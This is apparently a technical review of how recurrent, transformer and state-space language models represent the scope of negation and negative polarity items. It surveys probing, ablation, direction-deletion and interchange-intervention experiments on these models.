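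*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, all transformers, on this NPI illusion and two others that depend more on meaning. One of those was "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. The models matched human judgments more often on the NPI illusion than on the other two. But the results depended on whether the researchers measured sentence perplexity or the surprisal of one word, and no combination of model and measure matched human judgments throughout.

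### Whole sentences and single words

The choice of measure matters even for simple sentences. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, trained an LSTM with the same design as the Gulordava network and on the same data. They scored the network as correct on a pair of sentences if it gave the acceptable one a higher total probability. One pair was "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". In the harder pairs, both sentences contained "no", but in different places, as in "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous".

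| | Simple sentences | Across a relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40% | 41% |
| LSTM also trained on syntax | 48% | 73% |
| Model based on sequences of up to five words | 6% | 60% |
| People | 98% | 81% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the LSTM seems to have learned nothing useful about NPIs. Yet when Marvin and Linzen looked at the probability of each word, they found signs that the network did distinguish the two sentences at the NPI. The rest of the sentence outweighed the difference. For the simple pair, the comparison breaks down as follows:

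$$
\begin{aligned}
\log\frac{P(\text{No students have ever} \dots)}{P(\text{Most students have ever} \dots)} ={}& \log\frac{P(\text{No students have})}{P(\text{Most students have})} \\
&+ \log\frac{P(\text{ever} \mid \text{No students have})}{P(\text{ever} \mid \text{Most students have})} \\
&+ \text{the difference on later words}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose "No students have" is one-eighth as probable as "Most students have", but "ever" is four times as probable after "No students have" as after "Most students have". If the remaining words are equally probable in both sentences, the acceptable sentence is half as probable as the unacceptable one, and the network fails despite a clear licensing effect.

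Marvin and Linzen attribute the five-word model's score of 6 per cent to "no students" being rarer than "most students", and its 60 per cent on the harder pairs to "that the" being more common than "that no". Neither difference in frequency has anything to do with licensing. Whole-sentence scores can therefore make a network look worse than it is. The oddness of the rewritten sentences in Jumelet and Hupkes's experiment had the opposite effect.

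More generally, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that several kinds of linguistic violation raise a model's surprisal. Even a clean difference in surprisal between two similar sentences therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference in grammar.

Measuring surprisal at the NPI removes the influence of the other words' probabilities, but the result still depends on which sentences are compared. Wilcox and colleagues compared sentences with "no" in the main subject to sentences with "no" in the relative clause, and counted an answer as correct if the NPI was more probable in the first kind. Responding equally to every earlier negation doesn't help a network answer correctly in this comparison.

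They trained three models on about 950,000 words of news text: an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that also learned to predict the steps for building each sentence's parse tree, and a recurrent neural network grammar, which also predicted these steps and merged each completed phrase into a single vector. In all three, a "no" in the relative clause lowered the surprisal of "ever", as in "The senator that supported no measure has ever found any support". But the models trained on trees responded more to a "no" in the main subject. The recurrent neural network grammar was correct for 85 per cent of the sentences with "ever" and the tree-building LSTM for 88 per cent, both significantly better than the ordinary LSTM.

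With only 27 sets of sentences, the three-point difference between these models amounts to about one sentence, so merging phrases brought no visible benefit beyond that of learning to predict the tree. No model did better than chance on "any", possibly because its free-choice uses make it harder to learn. Wilcox and colleagues used about a hundredth as much text as Gulordava and colleagues, so the ordinary LSTM's poor result is weak evidence about the larger network. But the improvement from trees suggests that training on text alone does too little to teach an LSTM where a licensor's effect should stop.

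### Running the probe on these sentences

The probe correctly labelled 90 per cent of the first words after a scope, yet the same network's predictions were still affected by a "no" whose scope had ended. Either the network's hidden states encode the end of the scope but its predictions don't use that information, or the probe would also fail on sentences like these. Running the probe on them would show which is true, but nobody appears to have done so.

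The probe's training labels did not treat "no" as a licensor, so the test should use "did not" instead. It needs four openings:

| Opening | Is "had" in the scope of "not"? | Could "ever" come next? |
|---|---|---|
| The senators who did vote today had | there is no "not" | no |
| The senators who did not vote today had | no, the scope has ended | no |
| The senators did say they had | there is no "not" | no |
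| The senators did not say they had | yes | yes |

"Had" is three words after "not" in both negative openings, so distance cannot explain a difference between them. For each opening, let $L$ be the logarithm of the probability of "ever" divided by that of "often". Adding "not" changes $L$ by $\Delta_{\text{ended}}$ in the openings with a relative clause and by $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ in the other two. If the network has learned the licensing link, $\Delta_{\text{open}}$ is positive, and the ratio

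$$
r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ended}}}{\Delta_{\text{open}}}
$$

is near 0 if the network respects scope and near 1 if "not" has the same effect after its scope has ended. In "The senators who did not vote today had", the probe's label for "had" and the value of $r$ can combine in four ways:

| Probe's label | Value of $r$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| After the scope | well above 0 | Scope is readable, but the predictions do not obey it |
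| Inside the scope | well above 0 | The probe and the predictions both follow any earlier negation |
| After the scope | near 0 | The probe and the predictions both fit the correct scope |
| Inside the scope | near 0 | The predictions respect scope, but the probe relies on something else |

The probe can predict "after the scope" even when $r$ is high, because the probe and the output layer weight the numbers in the same hidden state differently. The state could contain one signal that a negation has occurred and another that its clause has ended. The probe could use both signals, while the output weights for "ever" respond mainly to the first.

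The original probe would not give a fair test, however. In its training data, every labelled scope contained an NPI, so label 5 never occurred before an "any" word. The probe could have learned that a scope cannot end until an NPI has appeared. It would then label "had" as inside the scope because the relative clause contains no "any", regardless of how the network represents clauses. Training a new probe on ordinary negated sentences as well would solve this, since the same tree patterns can label "They did not buy books". It would also make sense to count both labels 1 and 5 as outside the scope.

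The prediction test should come first, because the result with "no" might not hold for "did not". If the network makes the same kind of error as people, $r$ could be close to 0 with "did not" even though a misplaced "no" still makes "ever" more probable. The probe and the predictions would then not conflict on these sentences.

### Negation in recent models

Recent models reliably recognize that an NPI needs a licensor. Güven and colleagues tested 12 multilingual models with up to 70 billion parameters, and all of them preferred the acceptable sentence in more than 98 per cent of the English pairs, compared with 62 per cent for the five-word model. Models trained on only 20 million words, one for each of seven languages, also scored well above chance. But the pairs change or remove the licensor, as in "Have you sent this to congress yet?" and "You have sent this to congress yet". Like the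 2018 experiment of Jumelet and Hupkes, they do not test whether a model ignores a licensor in the wrong place.

A model can get the grammar of negation right and still misuse its meaning. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

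*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". These are failures to apply a negation, and they do not show whether the models can identify which words it covers.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, directly tested whether two models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, could identify the scope of a negation. They gave each model ten worked examples without instructions, then a new sentence from a collection of reviews with the negation word already marked. The model had to indicate the scope in one of four formats. For "I do not call customer service often", it had to copy out "not call customer service often", put brackets around the scope, give its last word, or write a 1 for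 each token inside the scope and a 0 for every other token.

| Format | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Add brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Write 0s and 1s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

For the last-word format, the simple rule is to choose the last word of the sentence. For the others, it is to choose the negation word and everything after it. GPT-J-6B barely beat the rule in one format and did much worse than it in the other three. Qwen3-4B clearly beat it in two. Even Qwen3-4B's best score is no higher than the 77.9 per cent that Fancellu and colleagues got on product reviews by stopping at punctuation, although the two tests used different selections of sentences.

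Qwen3-4B's scores are also inconsistent. When it copied out the scope, it found the last word in at least 76 per cent of the sentences, since every correct copy includes that word. When it had to give the last word alone, it was right in only 33 per cent. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in working out the task from the examples or producing the answer in the required form. A wrong answer in one format is weak evidence that a model has no information about scope, just as a low whole-sentence score was weak evidence that the LSTM had learned nothing about "ever".

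## How a recurrent network carries structural information from word to word

Even if a probe can decode scope at every word, the network may not be tracking it. To track scope, the network has to set a variable when it reads the licensor, keep its value through the scope and clear it at the end. The accuracy of Jumelet and Hupkes's probe does not show whether the network does this or recomputes the scope at every word.

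### Setting, keeping and clearing

The smallest machine that tracks scope has one variable, $s_t$, which is 1 inside a scope and 0 elsewhere:

$$
s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if word } t \text{ is a licensor}\\ 0 & \text{if word } t \text{ is the first word after the scope}\\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here is how it processes "He didn't have any relatives but he died":

```
word    He    did   n't   have  any   relatives  but    he    died
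step    keep  keep  set   keep  keep  keep       clear  keep  keep
s       0     0     1     1     1     1          0      0     0
```

The variable is easy to set because a short list of words triggers it, but it is harder to clear because no particular word marks the end of a scope. The machine therefore needs a second component that follows the sentence's structure and signals when the phrase has ended.

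An on/off variable is not enough when scopes are nested. In "She didn't say that the man who never calls had any money", the scope of "never" ends after "calls" while the scope of "n't" continues. Clearing the variable after "calls" would wrongly put "any" outside every scope. A counter avoids this error if it is set to 1 at the outermost licensor, rises by one when a clause opens inside the scope, and falls by one when a clause or the licensor's own verb phrase ends. The scope is open while the counter is above 0.

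```
word      She did n't say that the man who never calls had any money but she laughed
variable  0   0   1   1   1    1   1   1   1     1     0   0   0     0   0   0
counter   0   0   1   1   2    2   2   3   3     3     2   2   2     0   0   0
```

A counter can't distinguish one licensor from another, though. After "Did the man who didn't call", the question still licenses "ever", but "either" needs a negation, and the scope of "n't" has ended. To predict both words correctly, the network has to change its stored value from "negation" back to "question". That takes a stack, which saves the old value when a new scope opens and restores it when that scope closes. Sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep, so a stack with a few places would be enough.

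### Tracking or guessing again

A network could get most of the labels right without any such variable. At each word, it could guess from local cues, such as a recent negative word or a conjunction it has just read. The two kinds of network should differ in several ways:

| Test | Network that tracks scope | Network that guesses from local cues |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe at one word in the scope and test it at another | Works | Fails where the cues differ |
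| Change the state just after the licensor | The effect lasts until the scope ends | The effect wears off within a few words |
| Insert a misleading word | Little effect | The guess changes |
| Use a very long scope | Still correct | Less accurate as the cues recede |

A network that keeps only a slowly fading trace of "not" could pass the first two tests over short distances. Testing long scopes, and the words just after them, would reveal this.

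Real networks can fall between these extremes. In the arithmetic experiments, Hupkes and colleagues found that the running total their probe recovered changed a little at every symbol, whereas under the strategy they were testing for, the total often stays the same for several symbols. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM that reads in both directions to predict agreement in Basque, where a verb agrees with up to three nouns. It predicted the grammatical number of a transitive verb's subject with 87.1 per cent accuracy, rising to 90.6 per cent in sentences with a single verb, where the network doesn't have to work out which nouns belong to which verb. Their probes gave tentative evidence that the network used local cues instead of sentence structure.

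### Subject-verb number in the Gulordava network

Tracking number agreement takes the same three steps as tracking scope. In "The boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to record the plural number at "boys", keep it past "car" and use it at the verb. A noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number, such as "car", is called an attractor.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from the activity of the Gulordava network. They built a separate probe for the hidden state, the memory cell and each of the three gates in both layers. The training data came from every word of 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it did the reverse.

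| Layer and network's choice of verb | Hidden state | Memory cell | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, right | 74% | 76% | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| First layer, wrong | 57% | 58% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Second layer, right | 90% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Second layer, wrong | 62% | 65% | 61% | 60% | 60% |

The drop from 90 to 62 per cent connects the probe to the network's behaviour, unlike the published scores for the scope probe. But the averages do not show that the probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb. They did worse in between, which is puzzling because the network has to keep the subject's number there.

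Giulianelli and colleagues suspected the network stored the number in a different form there. To check, they trained a separate probe at each position from the subject (position 0) to the verb (position 6), with an attractor at position 3, and tested every probe at every position. For the second layer's memory cells, in sentences the network got right, probes trained at positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well across that range, while probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions. The encoding therefore changes just after the subject and then stays fairly stable, even across the attractor.

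In sentences the network got wrong, the probe's accuracy fell below chance at positions 4 and 5. A probe that does worse than guessing is most likely detecting the attractor's number, although Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contain the subject's number. Accuracy was already lower than in sentences the network got right at the first two positions, before the attractor, so part of the problem begins when the network first encodes the subject's number.

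The same could be true of scope. The 2018 scope probe used one set of weights for every position, so it may have missed information that the network encodes one way right after "n't" and another way four words later.

### Nudging the state

Giulianelli and colleagues also changed the number in mid-sentence. They stopped the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and moved the hidden states and memory cells of both layers slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights $w$, this amounts to

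$$
h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w,
$$

where $L$ is the probe's loss, $p$ is the probability it gives to "plural", and $y$ is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 if it should be singular. They set the step size $\eta$ to 0.5, then let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

The nudge raised accuracy on the agreement test from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for the original sentences (a net gain of 3 out of 41) and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for the nonsense versions (a net gain of 18 out of 369). In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had slightly preferred "suggest" to the correct "suggests". The nudge roughly halved the probability of "suggest", if the published values are natural logarithms, and barely changed that of "suggests".

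The formula contains $y$, the correct answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the network had the right grammatical number stored somewhere, or that a probe could correct the network's mistakes without being given the answer. The important result for tracking is that the probes remained more accurate for the rest of the sentence, even on the gates, which the nudge had not altered directly. Grammatical number written into the state at the subject was still present at the verb and affected the choice of verb form.

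### Two number units and a syntax unit

Lakretz and colleagues located the subject's number in the same network by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what fails. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Zeroing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when an attractor was present for only two units, both in the second layer. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

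| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet the guy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

These units behave much like the state machine. The input gate opens at the subject, letting its number into the cell, and then closes, which keeps the attractor from overwriting it. The forget gate stays high until the verb, so the cell retains the subject's number.

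The number units' gates need a signal that controls when they open and close. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many syntactic phrases were still open at each word, and looked for the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and its activity drops sharply afterwards. While it is active, its unusually strong connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. When its activity turns negative, the connections have the opposite effect, and the number units can store a new subject's number. A scope mechanism would need a similar signal to clear its variable. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units, because Lakretz and colleagues ablated the syntax units only as a group.

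The network also uses local cues. Ten other units in the second layer encode the number of the most recent noun, whatever its role, so they switch at the attractor. They are enough to predict the verb in "The boys greet", which is why removing unit 776 did no harm there. The long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network predicted the wrong verb, so Lakretz and colleagues suspect interference from the short-range units. This may also explain why Giulianelli and colleagues, whose probes used the whole layer, found that number looked corrupted. Similar interference could let a misplaced "no" raise the probability of "ever" even in a network that had correctly encoded where the scope ends.

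### One variable but no stack

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the ablations on 20 Italian-language networks of the same design. The gates behaved the same way in 19 of them. When a plural subject preceded a singular attractor, removing two units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to chance.

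They then tested whether a network could keep two numbers at once, using Italian versions of these sentences:

- The son says that the friend next to the boys knows ...
- The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid ...

In the "says" sentence, the first agreement is complete before the second begins. The main number unit in the Gulordava team's Italian network returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend", and the network made almost no errors. In the other sentence, the unit was still storing the number of "sons" when "girl" arrived. The network usually got "avoid" right, but when the two subjects differed in number, it got "loves" wrong more than half the time. Italian readers also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but they still did better than chance.

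The network can therefore set, keep and clear one grammatical number, but it has no stack for a second. A scope mechanism with the same limit would cause little trouble for "any", because the outer scope contains the inner one and is enough to license "any" in both. It would fail where the inner licensor allows a word that the outer one does not, such as "either" under negation inside a question.

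### The missing experiment on scope

An equivalent experiment for scope could set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeat the comparison of "ever" with "often" after "The senators did not say they had" and "The senators who did not vote today had". Zeroing a unit that stores the licensor should weaken the effect of "not" while the scope is open, especially over long distances. If a unit signals the end of the scope, zeroing it should strengthen the effect of "not" after the scope ends.

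There may be no such units. Almost every present-tense sentence trains a network on agreement, whereas NPIs are much rarer. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 review, also suggests that agreement is easier. It fitted a regression to results from 147 probing studies of transformers and found an effect on accuracy of 0.11 for agreement and −0.09 for negation and NPIs. If many units share the information about scope, removing any one of them will have little effect. It would be more informative to train probes at one position and test them at others, or to shift the state after "did" towards "negated" and check whether "ever" becomes more probable only until the scope ends.

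No one appears to have published either experiment on scope in an LSTM language model. The nearest recurrent example is a GRU trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, described in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020). The network stores its running estimate of the review's sentiment as a position along a line in the space of hidden states. "Good" and "bad" move the state along this line, while "not" moves it off the line to a region where positive words have less effect and negative words make the estimate more positive. The state then drifts back over five to ten steps.

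Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured the drift after "not" by following the word with blank padding. The effect of "not" seems to fade without regard to syntax, but they did not test whether real words, such as "but", would end it sooner. In an artificial language where "not" reversed exactly the next four words, a GRU learned to hold the displacement for four steps, so it can evidently learn a sharp boundary when its training rewards one.

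The closest experiments on language models used transformers. In Pythia-1b, *CausalGym* (2024) traced how information about a negated subject travels past a relative clause to license "any". It moves first to "that", then to the auxiliary and finally to the main verb, in successively later layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that disabling certain attention heads weakened the model's response to negation. Restoring the same heads moved the measure even further from its original value, which makes it harder to say what the heads contribute.

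### Probes for an unfinished parse

When to clear the variable depends on syntax, so it would help to know whether a left-to-right model maintains a parse of the sentence so far. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) tested this in GPT-2, a transformer, in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their probes predict the steps of a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word.

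A preliminary test with a simpler probe used the sentence "Even though the band left the party went on". Up to "party", the recovered tree had "the party" as the object of "left". At "went", "party" became the subject of a new clause. A scope probe could use a similar test at an ambiguous comma.

Eisape and colleagues found that a probe using the vectors of the top two items on a stack recovered more correct links than one that attended to all the earlier words. They take this as evidence for stack-like representations. However, the stack is part of the probe, and GPT-2 supplies only the vectors for the words on it. As a transformer, GPT-2 keeps a vector for every earlier word, so it doesn't need to store a stack. An LSTM would have to fit the same information into its current state.

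### State-space models and other recent designs

The newer recurrent networks include state-space models such as Mamba. Their basic update is

$$
h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t),
$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the layer. The gate $A$ decides how much of the old state to keep and $B$ adds new content. In an LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Dropping that dependence allows a state-space model to process all the words of a training text in parallel, but it limits what one layer can do.

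Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that two such layers can solve the flip-flop task for inputs of any length. The input contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read out the last bit written. Tracking a single scope is the same task, with a 1 written at the licensor, a 0 written at the end of the scope and everything else ignored. A small Mamba model reached zero error after about 1,400 training steps. Earlier work had found that an LSTM needed about 500 and that transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000. The paper also proves that two layers can match nested brackets up to a fixed depth. One layer counts the depth and the other stores the last bracket opened at each level, so the model needs no stack. In both tasks, though, explicit symbols mark when to update, whereas in English the model has to infer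 where a scope ends.

The known limits concern harder tasks. Sarrof and colleagues showed that models whose gates are never negative, such as Mamba, cannot determine whether arbitrarily long sequences contain an even or odd number of 1s. This could matter for working out whether a long series of negations cancels out, but not for deciding whether a scope is open. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that Mamba and its relatives cannot follow arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects, assuming a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. A simple recurrent network can do this with one layer. So can a state-space model if the input determines a full matrix that mixes the units of the state. The xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, combines layers whose gates depend on the previous hidden state with layers whose gates do not.

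A model may also fail to learn a solution that its design allows. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, added an instruction that restores the previous bit, much as the end of an inner scope should restore the outer one. A two-layer Mamba-2 model was 98.55 per cent accurate on sequences like those in training and 87.35 per cent on longer ones. When it had to undo ten writes in a row, accuracy fell to 41.10 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhou argues that the model had learned to flip the current bit instead of retrieving the old one. If the bits were random, flipping can't be the whole explanation, because ten flips return to the last bit written, which would be right half the time. The model was also tiny, and sentences rarely need to restore anything from ten levels down.

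In English, a comma may or may not end a scope, so the best a network can do is keep a probability for each possibility and revise it at the next word. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) shows that recurrences whose state update is linear can follow a machine whose state is always certain, and can reset completely when the input reveals the state. But they have trouble maintaining uncertain beliefs, because the stored values shrink unless a non-linear step rescales them. The shrinkage may not matter much over the word or two that usually settles an ambiguous comma.

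No one seems to have published a probe of a state-space model's states for negation or scope. Sarrof and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether language models of this kind learn their stack-free method. Mamba would suit such a study because $A(x_t)$ gives the fraction of its old value that each unit keeps at each word. For a unit that tracks scope, that fraction should stay near 1 from "not" to the end of the scope and drop towards 0 at the next word.

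## From readable information to information the model uses

The scope probe has 3,255 weights of its own, which the Gulordava network doesn't use to make its predictions. The probe's accuracy shows that scope can be extracted from the hidden states with those weights, but not that the network extracts it too. To test this, experimenters have to change the scope information inside the network and check whether its predictions change to match.

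### Properties the task did not require

The cleanest demonstration of the gap comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. For one version of the training data, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network choose between answers. They froze the trained network and trained a probe to tell past from present in new sentences. For comparison, they trained another network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for subject number and object number, keeping only singulars.

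The table gives the probes' accuracy. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The LSTMs read each sentence in both directions, and each probe received their last hidden state.

| Network and training pairs | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary pairs | 80.4% | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| LSTM, property constant | 78.4% | 78.9% | 72.8% |
| Sum of word vectors, ordinary pairs | 82.4% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
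| Sum of word vectors, property constant | 82.2% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| LSTM without GloVe, ordinary pairs | 63.9% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| LSTM without GloVe, property constant | 62.9% | 68.8% | 62.0% |

Making a property useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by less than three points. Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial GloVe vectors, since accuracy fell by about 16 points when the word vectors started at random. With random initial vectors, the probes still did better than chance, and about equally well whether or not the property varied in training. Memorizing words cannot explain this, because the words that reveal the property in the probe's test data did not occur in its training data.

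Ravichander and colleagues sorted the pairs automatically, and their method matched the labels of the probing data in only 88 to 89 per cent of cases, so some pairs with the wrong tense probably remained. They also built an artificial task without this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters "a" and "b", and the network had to judge whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at a random place in half of the strings, yet a probe could detect which strings contained it considerably better than chance. An LSTM updates its state at every letter, so the "c" presumably leaves a trace unless training leads the network to remove it. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, although they did the task just as well.

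A language model is a less clear-cut case, because almost any property of a sentence helps to predict some word. The end of a clause, for example, makes a comma or "and" more likely. A hidden state could therefore contain everything a scope probe needs because the network uses that information to predict punctuation, while its predictions of "any" and "ever" depend on something simpler. Any claim that the network uses scope has to specify which predictions it uses scope for.

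### Deleting a direction

If a network uses some information, removing it should make the network's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. Suppose a linear probe predicts a property from the vector $h$ with a weight vector $w$. Subtracting the component of $h$ that lies along $w$ gives

$$
h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w .
$$

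Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so the probe gives every word the same answer. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues train one on the altered vectors and delete its direction too. They repeat this until a new probe scores within a point of always choosing the most frequent answer. They then pass the altered vectors to the output layer and measure how often BERT still predicts the right word. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

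| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

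Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the effect of deletion (0.085, $p$ = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, and the accuracies are hard to compare, since a probe for names would be right 86 per cent of the time if it always answered "not a name". The result for grammatical relations is also weak evidence, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors does enormous damage.

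The result for phrase boundaries is the clearest and the most relevant to scope, which usually ends where a phrase ends. A probe identified the ends of phrases much more accurately than the 58.5 per cent it would get by always giving the most frequent answer, yet deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting a word it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context, deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, about one point more than random deletion did. BERT's last layer thus contains information about phrase ends that its output layer barely depends on. BERT may use the information earlier, since deleting it from the middle layers had more effect.

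### What deletion can miss or damage

Deletion removes everything that helps to predict the label, including features that only correlate with it. If the scope probe relies partly on clause boundaries, deleting its directions will also damage the model's information about those boundaries. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the deleted property as an additional input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered completely for parts of speech with 12 tags, so losing that property could account for the damage, but it recovered only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations.

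Losing information about parts of speech is a particular danger in an experiment on "any", because "any" and "some" are often determiners. When Elazar and colleagues deleted this information from BERT's representations, its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent, while random deletion had no such effect. If deleting scope also removed some part-of-speech information, "any" could become less probable for a reason unrelated to licensing. Comparing "any" with another determiner such as "the" would reveal this.

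Deletion can also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers sometimes recovered the property. An LSTM can recover it even more simply, because its memory cell keeps its own copy of the information. If we delete a direction from the hidden state at one word, the network can restore it at the next.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two objections into measurements. Completeness, $C$, is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, is how little it changes other properties. (This is a different selectivity from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares real labels with random ones.) Reliability combines the two:

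$$
R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}
$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but very low completeness, so its reliability is low. Canby and colleagues tested interventions on BERT using sentences like "the boy with the keys ... the door", with the verb hidden. The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of "boy" and leave that of "keys" the same. They measured both with separate probes trained on different sentences from those used to design the interventions.

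No method was reliable in every layer, but changing the property to its opposite was always more reliable than deleting it. Non-linear methods did better in early and middle layers, and linear ones did better in later layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may also do more unintended damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute to the target property.

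Canby and colleagues also defend causal tests in general. Critics had shown that a model could relearn a deleted property, but they had retrained the model after the deletion. To explain an existing model, an experimenter needs to know what it uses without retraining. The critics had also examined only linear deletion, which turned out to be among the less reliable methods.

### Swapping one component between sentences

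A less destructive test gives the network a value from another sentence. Take two openings, "The senators did say they had" and "The senators did not say they had". The opening to change is the base, and the one that supplies the new value is the source. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states after "had" and $a$ is a direction of length 1, the swap is

$$
h' = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\, a .
$$

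The new state has the source's value along $a$ and matches the base in all other directions. If $a$ carries the information that licenses "ever", the swap should make "ever" more probable after the sentence without "not".

Swapping an LSTM's entire state would be uninformative, because the network would then continue exactly as it would after the source input. A swap is informative only if it replaces part of the state, and the result depends on choosing the right part.

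Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show that swapping single hidden units can miss information a network represents across several units. Their example is a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1 and answers "yes" when its output is positive. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the two hidden units mixes them. For the inputs 0 and 1, the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2. To change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network, we could copy the first hidden unit from a run on 1 and 1, where it is 0.60. The output is then −0.26, which is still "no", although the network answers "yes" when both inputs really are 1. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees before the swap separates the inputs, and the swap then gives the right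 answer.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The experimenter first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might follow and works out what it would answer after each swap. The search then learns a rotation $R$ that makes the network give those answers:

$$
h' = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R h_b + D\,R h_s\big), \qquad
\min_R \; -\sum \log P(y^{*} \mid h')
$$

The matrix $D$ selects the rotated dimensions to swap, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $y^{*}$ is the algorithm's answer. The network is frozen, so training changes only the rotation. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a label, alignment search is trained to change the network's behaviour.

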